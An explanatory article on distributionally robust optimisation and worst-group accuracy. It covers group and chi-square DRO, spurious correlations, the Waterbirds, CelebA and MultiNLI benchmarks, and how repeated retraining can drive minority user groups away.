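# Distributionally robust optimisation and worst-group accuracy

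## Average loss, groups and worst-group accuracy

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training a model, or making any decision under uncertainty, to perform as well as possible in the worst case across a chosen set of probability distributions. Ordinary machine learning trains a model to minimise average loss on one distribution, the one that produced the training data. Such a model can be accurate overall and still be wrong most of the time for a small population or an unusual kind of input. Worst-group accuracy measures this failure as the accuracy on the group of examples where the model is least accurate.

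In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. DRO sits between optimising the average outcome under a single assumed distribution, which can go badly wrong if the assumption is off, and guarding against the worst single outcome, which is often too cautious to be useful.

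### Loss, fit and the generalisation gap

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Training normally uses a smoother version, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

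Write θ for the model's adjustable weights, x for an input and y for its label. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in the literature, picks the weights with the lowest mean loss ℓ over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The method assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training set. Developers estimate the loss on new inputs by measuring it on a test set held back from training. They usually hold back a validation set too, for choosing settings such as the length of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the test loss and the training loss. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe it as the gap between what you see and what you get.

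An overparameterised model is large enough to fit every training example perfectly, as many neural networks are. Such a model can reach perfect training accuracy whether or not it performs well on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trained on the true labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 89% on the test set. When they replaced the labels with random ones, it still reached 100% on the training set but scored 9.8% on the test set, no better than guessing.

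Regularisation is meant to stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A weight penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights, and early stopping ends training before the fit is complete. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the weight penalty and the random cropping of images, test accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%, although classical statisticians consider some such restraint essential for large models. At ordinary strengths, the penalty had not prevented a perfect fit.

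Those results concern averages, and the generalisation gap can differ greatly between groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models trained on average loss with deliberately confounded image data had high overall accuracy in both training and validation. The models often classified the minority groups perfectly in training but did consistently poorly on them in validation and test data.

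### A failing group inside a good average

A test set might have 1,000 examples, 950 from a majority group and 50 from a minority group. If a model gets 931 of the majority examples right (98%) and 2 of the minority examples (4%), its average accuracy is 93.3% and its worst-group accuracy is 4%.

If the minority's share is α, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}_{\text{majority}} + \alpha\,\text{acc}_{\text{minority}}$$

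With α at 0.05, the minority can add at most five percentage points to average accuracy. A model that is wrong on every minority example still averages above 90% if its majority accuracy is above about 94.7%.

The same arithmetic affects which model a developer chooses. Suppose a second model gets 27 of the 50 minority examples right (54%) and 901 of the majority examples (94.8%). Many people would prefer this model, but it gets 928 examples right in total and the first model gets 933, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would reject it. Average loss has the same bias because it also weights each group by its size.

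Trained networks do show gaps this wide. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image network on average loss to tell waterbirds from landbirds. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was 93.8% but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. That gap is extreme, since training to convergence raised worst-group accuracy to 60% and average accuracy to 97.3%.

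Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term representation disparity for low average loss combined with high loss on some small group. Their main example is a speech recogniser with high overall accuracy but high error rates on minority accents. Disparity amplification is the widening of this gap over repeated rounds of training, which can happen if the poorly served speakers stop using the product and the developer retrains it on those who remain.

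### Two causes of a weak group

A model may do badly on a group just because the group contributes little to the average loss. In a toy problem from Hashimoto and colleagues, the model is a single number θ, every user in one group wants it to be −1, every user in the other wants it to be 1, and the loss is the squared distance. With groups of equal size, the average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where everyone has a loss of 1. If the first group makes up 95% of users, the average is lowest at θ = −0.9, where the majority's loss is 0.01, the minority's is 3.61 and the average is 0.19. The minority's loss is high because one number cannot suit both groups and the average gives more weight to the larger one, not because the model relies on a misleading cue.

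The other cause is a spurious correlation, a link between the label and an irrelevant attribute that holds in most of the training data but not in every group. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, a network can classify most of them by the background alone, but it will then misclassify a waterbird in a forest. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) separates core features, which carry information about the label, from spurious features, which carry information about the attribute.

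In the toy problem, every improvement for the minority makes the model worse for the majority. But with a spurious correlation, a model that used the core features could in principle perform well on all groups, and switching to it would lower average accuracy only by whatever the shortcut had been adding.

Why would training settle on the background when the bird is there to be used? Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give an answer for linear classifiers fitted on top of a network's internal representation. Rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance, and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight along direction k in the rescaled data. The usual penalty on squared weights then becomes

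$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the original variance along that direction. Relying on a high-variance direction is cheap and relying on a low-variance one is expensive. So if backgrounds account for more of the variation between photographs than birds do, the penalty favours the background. The algebra is exact. That spurious features tend to be the high-variance ones is a premise which Holstege and colleagues take from earlier work, and it need not hold in every dataset.

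Real data often combine several problems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, factor a model's probability for a label into one term for the core features, one for the attribute and one for how common the label is. The attribute term is

$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}$$

and it is well above 1 when attribute a turns up with label y much more often than it does in general. That is their definition of a spurious correlation. They keep it apart from attribute imbalance, where some values of the attribute are rare, and from class imbalance, where some labels are rare. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) also mentions subgroups whose examples received their labels differently. Changing the weight of a group does nothing to correct its labels, so that possibility is worth ruling out before any of the methods below.

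### The worst case over a set of distributions

DRO replaces the average over the training data with a maximum over a set of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

In the formula, a model θ has an expected loss under each distribution Q in the set 𝒬. The highest of these losses is the model's score, and the aim of training is to find the model with the lowest score. The set 𝒬 is the uncertainty set, which Kuhn and colleagues call the ambiguity set. If it contains only the distribution of the training data, the formula reduces to average-loss training. If it is very large, the model is trained for populations that will never exist.

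Chi-square DRO takes the worst case over all distributions within a chosen chi-square distance of the data, so it needs no group labels. However, that worst case may not correspond to any real group. Group DRO takes the worst case over mixtures of groups labelled beforehand. This allows much larger shifts from the training data, but only through changes in the proportions of those groups.

For group DRO the inner maximum has a simple solution. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The maximum therefore puts all the weight on the worst group, and the objective becomes

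$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group g. Worst-group accuracy fits the same picture. As Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out, it amounts to testing the model on a population made up entirely of its worst group.

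In the toy problem, group DRO moves θ from −0.9 to 0. The minority's loss falls from 3.61 to 1, the majority's rises from 0.01 to 1, and the average rises from 0.19 to 1. Whether that is a good trade is a question of values.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Much of the evidence on worst-group accuracy comes from three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues built or adapted in 2019. In all three, each example has a label and an attribute that correlates with it, and every combination of the two forms a group. Waterbirds and CelebA each have four groups, from two labels and two attribute values, while MultiNLI has six because it has three labels.

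Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, made by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the groups by their shares of the training set when they report average accuracy. They also warn that tuning a model would be harder if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds are labelled as waterbirds and that some backgrounds contain extra birds. On a corrected version of the dataset,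 average-loss training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the earlier 60%.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the hair is blond, and the attribute is gender. Both come from the dataset's own annotations.

In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that are disproportionately common among the contradictions in this crowdsourced dataset. The official test set is available only through online leaderboards, which don't give accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public examples and split them again into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test data.

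Waterbirds has 4,795 training examples, CelebA has 162,770 and MultiNLI has 206,175. The group counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024) for Waterbirds and CelebA, and from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) for MultiNLI. The smallest group in each dataset is in bold.

| Dataset | Group (label, attribute) | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
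|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| | **waterbird, land** | **56** | **1.2%** | **642** |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| | not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| | **blond, male** | **1,387** | **0.9%** | **180** |
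| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 34,597 |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 6,655 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 40,496 |
| | **entailment, negation** | **1,521** | **0.7%** | **886** |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 39,930 |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 1,148 |

The datasets share a structure, but their correlations differ considerably. In Waterbirds, both backgrounds predict the type of bird well, since 98% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85% of those on water are waterbirds. In CelebA, only 2% of the men are blond, so being male nearly rules out blond hair, but only 24% of the women are blond, so being female doesn't make blond the more likely label. In MultiNLI, 76% of the examples with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one. The second figure is barely below the overall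 rate of 33%, so the shortcut helps only on the 7% or so of examples that contain a negation word. Yang and colleagues find a spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, but class MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance alone. A method's success on Waterbirds may therefore depend on a kind of shortcut that is mostly absent from MultiNLI.

The smallest groups also limit how finely progress can be measured. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so the prediction for a single photograph can change accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

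## Checking whether retraining drives a group away

Retraining on the remaining users can widen the gap between groups, depending on how many users leave, how many join and how much the retrained model changes in response. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled this feedback loop and derived a condition under which an even split between groups breaks down.

### The retraining loop

Time runs in rounds. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users in group k in round t, and $R_k(\theta)$ the group's expected loss under the model θ. The retention function ν turns that loss into the fraction of users who stay, and $b_k$ new users join the group in every round:

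$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Suppose a group has 1,000 users and the model is wrong for 20% of them. If the fraction who leave equals the error rate and 150 people join, the group has 800 + 150 = 950 users in the next round.

The developer trains the next model to minimise average loss on data from current users, so each group counts in proportion to its share of them. The new model changes each group's loss, which changes how many of its users stay. This repeats each time the model is retrained.

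A fixed point is a set of user counts that a round leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, every group gains as many users as it loses, so $\lambda_k^* = b_k/(1-\nu(R_k))$. The fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. Disturbances are unavoidable in practice because every training set is a finite random sample.

### When an even split is unstable

Proposition 1 in the paper covers any fixed point of this process, provided the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction around a single minimum. If a few extra users join one group, some of them stay for the next round, which carries part of the disturbance forward. They also raise the group's share of the data, so the retrained model fits that group slightly better and the others slightly worse, which changes how many users each group keeps. The proposition combines both effects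 in one matrix. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which particular patterns of disturbance grow or shrink in a round, and the fixed point is unstable if any of them exceeds 1 in absolute value.

Corollary 1 applies this to K groups with equal numbers of users and the same loss R. The even split is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^{\top}\big) \;>\; \frac{K\,\big(1-\nu(R)\big)}{-\nu'(R)}$$

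On the left, each row of ∇L is the gradient of one group's loss with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$, or ρ for short, denotes the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how strongly the groups' losses respond to a change in their shares. With two groups, if the first group's share rises by a small amount x and the second's falls by x, the first group's loss falls by about ρx and the second's rises by about ρx.

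The right side describes the users. The numerator contains the fraction who leave each round, and the denominator is the extra fraction who leave for each unit of extra loss. High turnover protects an even split, because newcomers arrive in equal numbers and dilute any imbalance. Retention that reacts sharply to loss works against it. Rearranging the condition gives the factor by which a small imbalance grows in one round:

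$$g = \nu(R) + \frac{-\nu'(R)\,\rho}{K}$$

### Estimating a mean and a median

The toy problem from the previous section, with groups at −1 and 1, shows the condition at work. Because the loss is squared distance, average-loss training sets θ to the mean of the data, which is 0 for equal groups and gives everyone a loss of 1. The gradients of the two groups' losses are 2 and −2, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2, so the matrix on the left is

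$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix}4 & -4\\ -4 & 4\end{bmatrix}$$

and its largest eigenvalue is 4. (The paper gives the second derivative as 1/2, which is really its inverse, but the result of 4 is correct.) Hashimoto and colleagues choose the retention function exp(−loss), so about 37% of users stay each round. The right side is then 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, the even split is unstable.

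A direct calculation confirms it. Let the group at 1 have (1 + δ) times its fixed-point count and the group at −1 have (1 − δ) times its own, for some small δ. The mean moves to θ = δ. The larger group's loss falls to (1 − δ)², which is about 1 − 2δ, and its retention rises to about (1 + 2δ)/e. The number who stay is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\delta)(1+2\delta)}{e} \approx \frac{1+3\delta}{e}$$

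New arrivals are the same as before, so the imbalance goes from δ to 3δ/e. While it is small, it grows by a factor of about 1.10 per round and doubles roughly every seven rounds.

The model keeps drifting towards a perfect fit for one group. As θ approaches 1, the larger group's loss approaches zero, hardly any of its users leave, and it keeps growing. The smaller group's loss approaches 4, which drives away 98% of its users each round. Its count settles at about 1.02 times the number of new arrivals, compared with 1.58 times at the even split. The group never disappears, but its share of the data falls towards zero. The average loss falls from 1 towards 0, so a developer who watched only the average would think the service was improving.

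The split can become more stable as users become more sensitive to loss. With retention exp(−c × loss), the growth factor is (1 + 2c)e^(−c), which is 1.21 for c = 0.5, 1.10 for c = 1 and 0.68 for c = 2. At c = 2, only 14% of users stay each round, and the equal arrivals restore the balance faster than retraining upsets it. An operator therefore needs to know the level of retention as well as its sensitivity to loss.

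Median estimation, which replaces the squared distance with the absolute distance, is worse. With equal groups, every value between −1 and 1 gives the same average loss, including the fair choice of 0. But if one group has even one more user than the other, the best value moves to that group's position, which gives the larger group a loss of 0 and the smaller one a loss of 2. The smallest imbalance therefore causes the largest possible shift, whereas in mean estimation it causes a small shift that high turnover can absorb, and no retention function can make the even split stable in median estimation. Hashimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three groups at the corners of a triangle and distance as the loss. Under average-loss training, the only stable outcomes were those in which one group dominated.

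### Two equal groups that drift apart

The main simulation uses a classifier and two groups of points, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each group has its own ideal boundary between the two labels. A horizontal boundary through the origin is accurate for both groups, while the best boundary for either group classifies only half of the other's points correctly. Both groups start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 per round, and the fraction who leave equals the error rate.

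At first the classifier had similarly high accuracy on both groups. Then one group happened to have slightly fewer users, and retraining favoured the other. In the run shown in the paper, hardly any data came from the right-hand group after 500 rounds. In most of the ten runs, accuracy on the minority group fell rapidly after about round 300. Chi-square DRO, the proposed remedy, prevented this drop.

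Under the update rule, a group can almost vanish from the data even though 1,000 new members join every round. If its error rate is 50%, its count levels off at 2,000, whereas a group with no errors would lose nobody and reach half a million in 500 rounds. A company that retrains weekly takes almost six years to complete 300 rounds, and one that retrains daily takes ten months. Daily retraining only speeds up the group's decline if users also decide that quickly whether to leave.

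### Unequal groups and stable models

Few services start with equal groups. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) use the same rule for arrivals and departures but allow the groups to start unequal. They assume that when a group's share rises, its retention rises and the other group's falls. This generally holds when training minimises average loss and the same loss drives departures. If the initial shares also match the arrivals and both groups are still growing, the group with better retention at the start gains share in every later round, and the difference in retention keeps widening.

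A widening gap need not end in disappearance. If the retention rates of groups a and b settle at $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, the sizes of the groups settle at the ratio

$$\frac{N_a}{N_b} = \frac{b_a}{b_b}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_b}{1-\pi_a}$$

With equal arrivals and final retention rates of 95% and 80%, the better-served group ends up four times as large as the badly served group, which makes up 20% of the users.

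More recent work treats such loops as cases of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it operates on. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The field's basic tool is the distribution map, which assigns to each model the data distribution that results from deploying it. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the resulting data gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces.

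Neither property protects a minority. In the mean-estimation problem, repeated retraining moves towards a model that fits one group perfectly and has almost none of the other group left in its data. Further retraining would not change that model, and its average loss is as low as possible.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups, located at 1 and 0, that start with shares of 70% and 30%. The loss is squared distance, and in each round the majority's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the groups' losses. If the developer refits the model to the current shares each round, the majority's excess over 50% grows by a fifth per round, and the minority is gone by the sixth round. The process ends with a stable model trained only on the majority.

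They also restate a condition from earlier work for retraining to converge to a unique stable model:

$$\epsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

Here γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards, β limits how fast its gradient can change, and ε limits how far the data can shift in response to a change in the model or in the previous data. If this condition holds, retraining will converge, but some groups may have left by then. Trying to keep them can also prevent convergence, as Jin and colleagues show for common fairness penalties and standard DRO reweighting applied in every round.

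### Who joins and who leaves

The user-count model assumes that the number of new users in each group stays constant. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example in which this number varies. A platform has 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. In each round, a user in the first group has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 50% in the second. Users who receive none leave, and newcomers replace them in proportion to the groups' current shares.

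The first group's share, p, falls on average by 0.1p(1 − p) per round, about 2.5 percentage points in the first round, and keeps falling until almost nobody in the group remains. If the same constant number of new users joined each group every round, the same retention rates would leave the first group with 45% of users. The platform in this example never retrains anything, so a fixed difference in retention is enough to empty a group if recruitment depends on who is already there, as it may when a service spreads by word of mouth.

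Hashimoto and colleagues also assume that users decide independently whether to stay. But De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people on a platform influence one another's preferences. If friends leave together, chance disturbances are larger than the model predicts.

### Competing services

In the original model, a user can only stay or leave. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) lets users divide their time between several services, each of which keeps adjusting its model to its current users. If users move towards services with lower loss and every service reduces the loss of its current users, total loss never rises. Apart from some fragile exceptions, each group uses a single service in every stable outcome. In the toy problem, one service could settle at −1 and another at 1, giving both groups zero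 loss.

A small group can still do very badly. In a variant of an example in the paper, two services serve three groups, which make up 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% of users and have their lowest loss at θ = 0, 1 and 20 respectively. The total loss is lowest, at about 0.25, when one service serves both large groups at θ = 0.5 and the other serves only the small group. But it is also stable for one service to serve only the first group while the other serves the remaining two at about θ = 1.38, because any group that switched would have a higher loss. The small group's loss is then about 347, and the total is about 3.5.

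Dean and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations. One used census data on commuting times for six racial groups, which ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population and sorted themselves among three services. In another, total loss fell as new services entered the market, but some groups' losses rose.

Adding decision-makers can even make things worse where people cannot choose freely. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, simulated institutions that select from one pool of applicants. When only some admitted applicants served as role models for later ones, the under-represented group could shrink steadily if the institutions did not coordinate their decisions. The study concerns admissions and hiring, so it bears only indirectly on whether users stay with a service.

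Competition makes a fall in a group's share of users harder to interpret. The users who left may now have a better service elsewhere or none, and the operator's records look the same in both cases.

### Loss and satisfaction

The model also assumes that people leave because of the loss the developer minimises. Hashimoto and colleagues found signs of a mismatch in their user study of text autocompletion, where people seemed to value having slang completed more than common words. In lending or hiring, applicants may care more about being rejected than about the model's accuracy.

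Zhang and colleagues show that the choice of remedy depends on why people leave. They simulated departures driven by classification error under several fairness rules. Equalising the groups' losses kept their shares in line with arrivals. Three other rules did not: using the same decision threshold for both groups, equalising their rates of positive decisions, and equalising their false positive rates. Under these rules, one group came to dominate, even in some cases where the other had more arrivals. If rejections drove people away instead, equalising losses would offer no such protection.

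A service also learns little about people who have left. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study decision-makers who observe outcomes only for the people they accept, such as a lender who never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They show that retraining only on the observed outcomes can undermine the usual convergence guarantees. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how much an app's current users can reveal about potential users when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, current users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. Good results among those who stayed are therefore weak evidence that the model would work for those who left.

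### Evidence from real services

The most direct evidence comes from *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 410 million user-item interactions on a commercial music platform. It compared two groups, users with at least 70% of their interactions on popular items and users with at least 70% on niche items, and counted users as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the niche users left, compared with a quarter of the popular-music users. Users who left also tended to click on items further down the recommendation list, which suggests that the top recommendations suited them less well.

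These figures show a large difference in retention between groups with different tastes, but they do not show that poor recommendations caused it, since niche listeners might also differ in how often they use any music service. They also do not show that retraining makes matters worse over time. To examine that, Shashidhar and colleagues fitted a two-group model to the data and ran it for 100,000 steps, after which the niche group had stopped using the simulated service.

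Their theory also identifies cases in which neither group has to leave. If the two groups' features are different enough, a single classifier can recognise both and give each what it wants. Otherwise, the minority starts to withdraw when the majority's share of users exceeds a threshold. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so the minority left when the groups were equal in size, but both stayed when the so-called majority made up only 25% of users.

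In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of retraining, though for restaurants and other food venues rather than groups of users. They used recorded movements from four US metropolitan areas to simulate three years of recommendations, and compared algorithms retrained weekly with the same algorithms trained once. Under every retrained algorithm, at least a fifth of the venues stopped receiving visits from simulated residents, and retraining caused more than half of this loss in every area.

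There is also reason to be cautious about simulations. Earlier simulations had found that recommendations can make each person's consumption more varied while making consumption across all users less so, but a randomised field experiment on Spotify found the reverse. The case for disparity amplification has the same weakness. Its mathematics is sound and the difference in retention on the music platform is large, but none of these studies follows a real group through poor accuracy, departures and worse accuracy after retraining.

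### What an operator can measure

An operator can test whether the loop exists, because each part of Corollary 1 is measurable. The operator can compute each group's retention from activity records, as the fraction of its users active in one retraining period who are still active in the next. A gap in retention between groups is a warning, but even equal retention can be unstable.

How much errors affect retention is harder to estimate, because people who experience more errors may also differ in other ways. Many companies already assign users at random to different versions of a model before a full release. If the versions differ in accuracy for a group, comparing the group's retention rates under each version estimates the effect.

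The developer can measure how the model responds to a change in a group's share of the training data without deploying it. They can raise and lower that share by a few percentage points, retrain each time and measure every group's loss on a fixed test set.

Suppose two groups of equal size have a retention rate of 90%, and each extra percentage point of error lowers retention by half a point. The threshold in Corollary 1 is then 2 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.4. If moving one percentage point of the data from one group to the other changes each group's error rate by more than 0.4 points, the even split is unstable. If the change is 0.1 points, the growth factor is 0.925 and small imbalances die out. For unequal groups, the operator can put the same measurements into the update rule and apply it repeatedly.

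The operator can check these estimates against each group's share of users over time, as long as it records arrivals separately. A group's share can fall because fewer people join, even if retention hasn't changed, and it can stay steady despite heavy departures if recruitment makes up for them. Early trends may also reverse. In one of the simulations by Shashidhar and colleagues, participation in both groups rose at first, but the threshold for the majority's share then fell from 53% to 49%, below its actual share of 50%, and the minority began to leave.

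The same record should include loss by group, but a developer should not calculate it only from current users. If the users for whom the model makes the most errors leave first, their group's average loss can fall without any improvement in the model. A fixed test set that includes inputs from former users avoids this problem. All of these measurements require group labels for at least a sample of users, and many services do not have such labels.

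## Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

A service may lack group labels because it does not ask about accent or ethnicity, or because nobody knows in advance which groups the model will serve badly. The usual measures of group fairness need complete demographic information in both training and evaluation, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out. A developer who infers the missing labels from other data introduces some error. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid the need for labels with chi-square DRO, using an uncertainty set large enough to contain every unknown group. The developer only has to supply a lower limit on the smallest group's share.

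### The chi-square ball

Let P be the distribution of the data and Q another distribution over the same examples. The weight w of an example is the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P, so a weight of 2 means that the example is twice as common under Q. The chi-square divergence is the average squared distance of the weights from 1:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

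The uncertainty set of chi-square DRO is the chi-square ball of radius r, which contains every distribution Q whose chi-square divergence from P is at most r.

Every group is itself a distribution of this kind. If a group makes up a share α of the data, a population consisting only of that group gives its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else a weight of 0. Its divergence from the data is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2 + (1-\alpha)(0-1)^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}-1$$

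For a share of 0.2, the weight is 5 and the divergence is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. A ball of radius 4 therefore contains every group that makes up at least 20% of the data, and no such group can have a higher expected loss than the worst case in the ball. If the same example could come from more than one group, the weights are less extreme and the divergence is smaller.

Proposition 2 in Hashimoto and colleagues' paper gives a larger radius than necessary, (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a group that makes up 20% of the data (α = 0.2). Their proof uses the squared distance inside the group, 16, for every example, although the 80% of examples outside the group contribute only 1 each. A ball of radius 16 protects groups down to 1/17 of the data, or about 6%, so a developer who used it to protect groups of 20% would train a more cautious model than needed.

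The proposition is wrong for a group that makes up more than half of the data. For a group with a share of 0.8, it gives a radius of 0.0625, but the group's actual divergence is 0.25. If everyone in that group has a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, the worst-case loss within a radius of 0.0625 is 0.9, which is below the group's true loss. The method still works because the developer sets the radius from the smallest group. With two or more groups, the smallest group's share α is at most half, so the radius, (1/α − 1)², is at least as large as the divergence, 1/α − 1. That radius is also large enough for every larger group.

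### Training above a threshold

A developer cannot try all the distributions in the ball one by one. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a dual formula that replaces the search with a choice of one number, the threshold η:

$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+r}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\right\}$$

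Here $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss $\ell$ exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it does not. At radius 4 the constant in front is √5, or about 2.24.

The constant is easy to get wrong because conventions differ. Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of one half in their definition of the divergence, which makes the constant √(1 + 2r). Hashimoto and colleagues omit the half from the divergence but keep the 2 in the constant. For a share of 0.2, they would therefore use √33, although the correct constant for their radius of 16 is √17. Taken literally, √33 corresponds to a radius of 32, which protects groups as small as 3% of the data.

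To train a model, the developer fixes a threshold and minimises the average of the squared excess. They repeat this for other thresholds and keep the model with the lowest value of the whole expression. If the loss is convex in the model's weights, that value is a convex function of the threshold, and a binary search will find the minimum. For a neural network, the developer tunes the threshold like any other hyperparameter.

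Examples whose loss is below the threshold have no influence on training. Above it, an example's influence is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold, so an example 0.6 above has three times the influence of one 0.2 above. In the toy problem with a 5% minority, chi-square DRO with a radius of 19 moves θ to 0, the same answer that group DRO reaches with labels. Hashimoto and colleagues show a similar result for median estimation with a 10% minority, where DRO puts the estimate close to 0 instead of on the majority.

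Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compute the worst-case weights for the examples separately within each small random batch of training data. On average this underestimates the true worst case, but they prove limits on the error. For convex losses, the number of gradient computations need not grow with the size of the training set or the number of model parameters. In their experiments with linear models that classified digits and ImageNet photographs, the error was negligible even with batches of ten. The batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use the whole training set at each step.

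### The worst fraction of losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a simpler objective with the same purpose. At level α it is the mean of the worst fraction α of the losses, so at 0.2 it averages the worst fifth. Its dual formula has the same form as before, but without the square:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\right\}$$

The uncertainty set of CVaR contains every distribution in which no example has a weight above 1/α. Duchi and Namkoong show that these are exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data, however oddly someone might draw their boundaries. If no weight exceeds 1/α, the average squared weight cannot exceed 1/α either, and the divergence is at most 1/α − 1. All of these subpopulations therefore lie inside the chi-square ball, which gives the ordering

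$$\text{worst group's loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \text{chi-square worst case}$$

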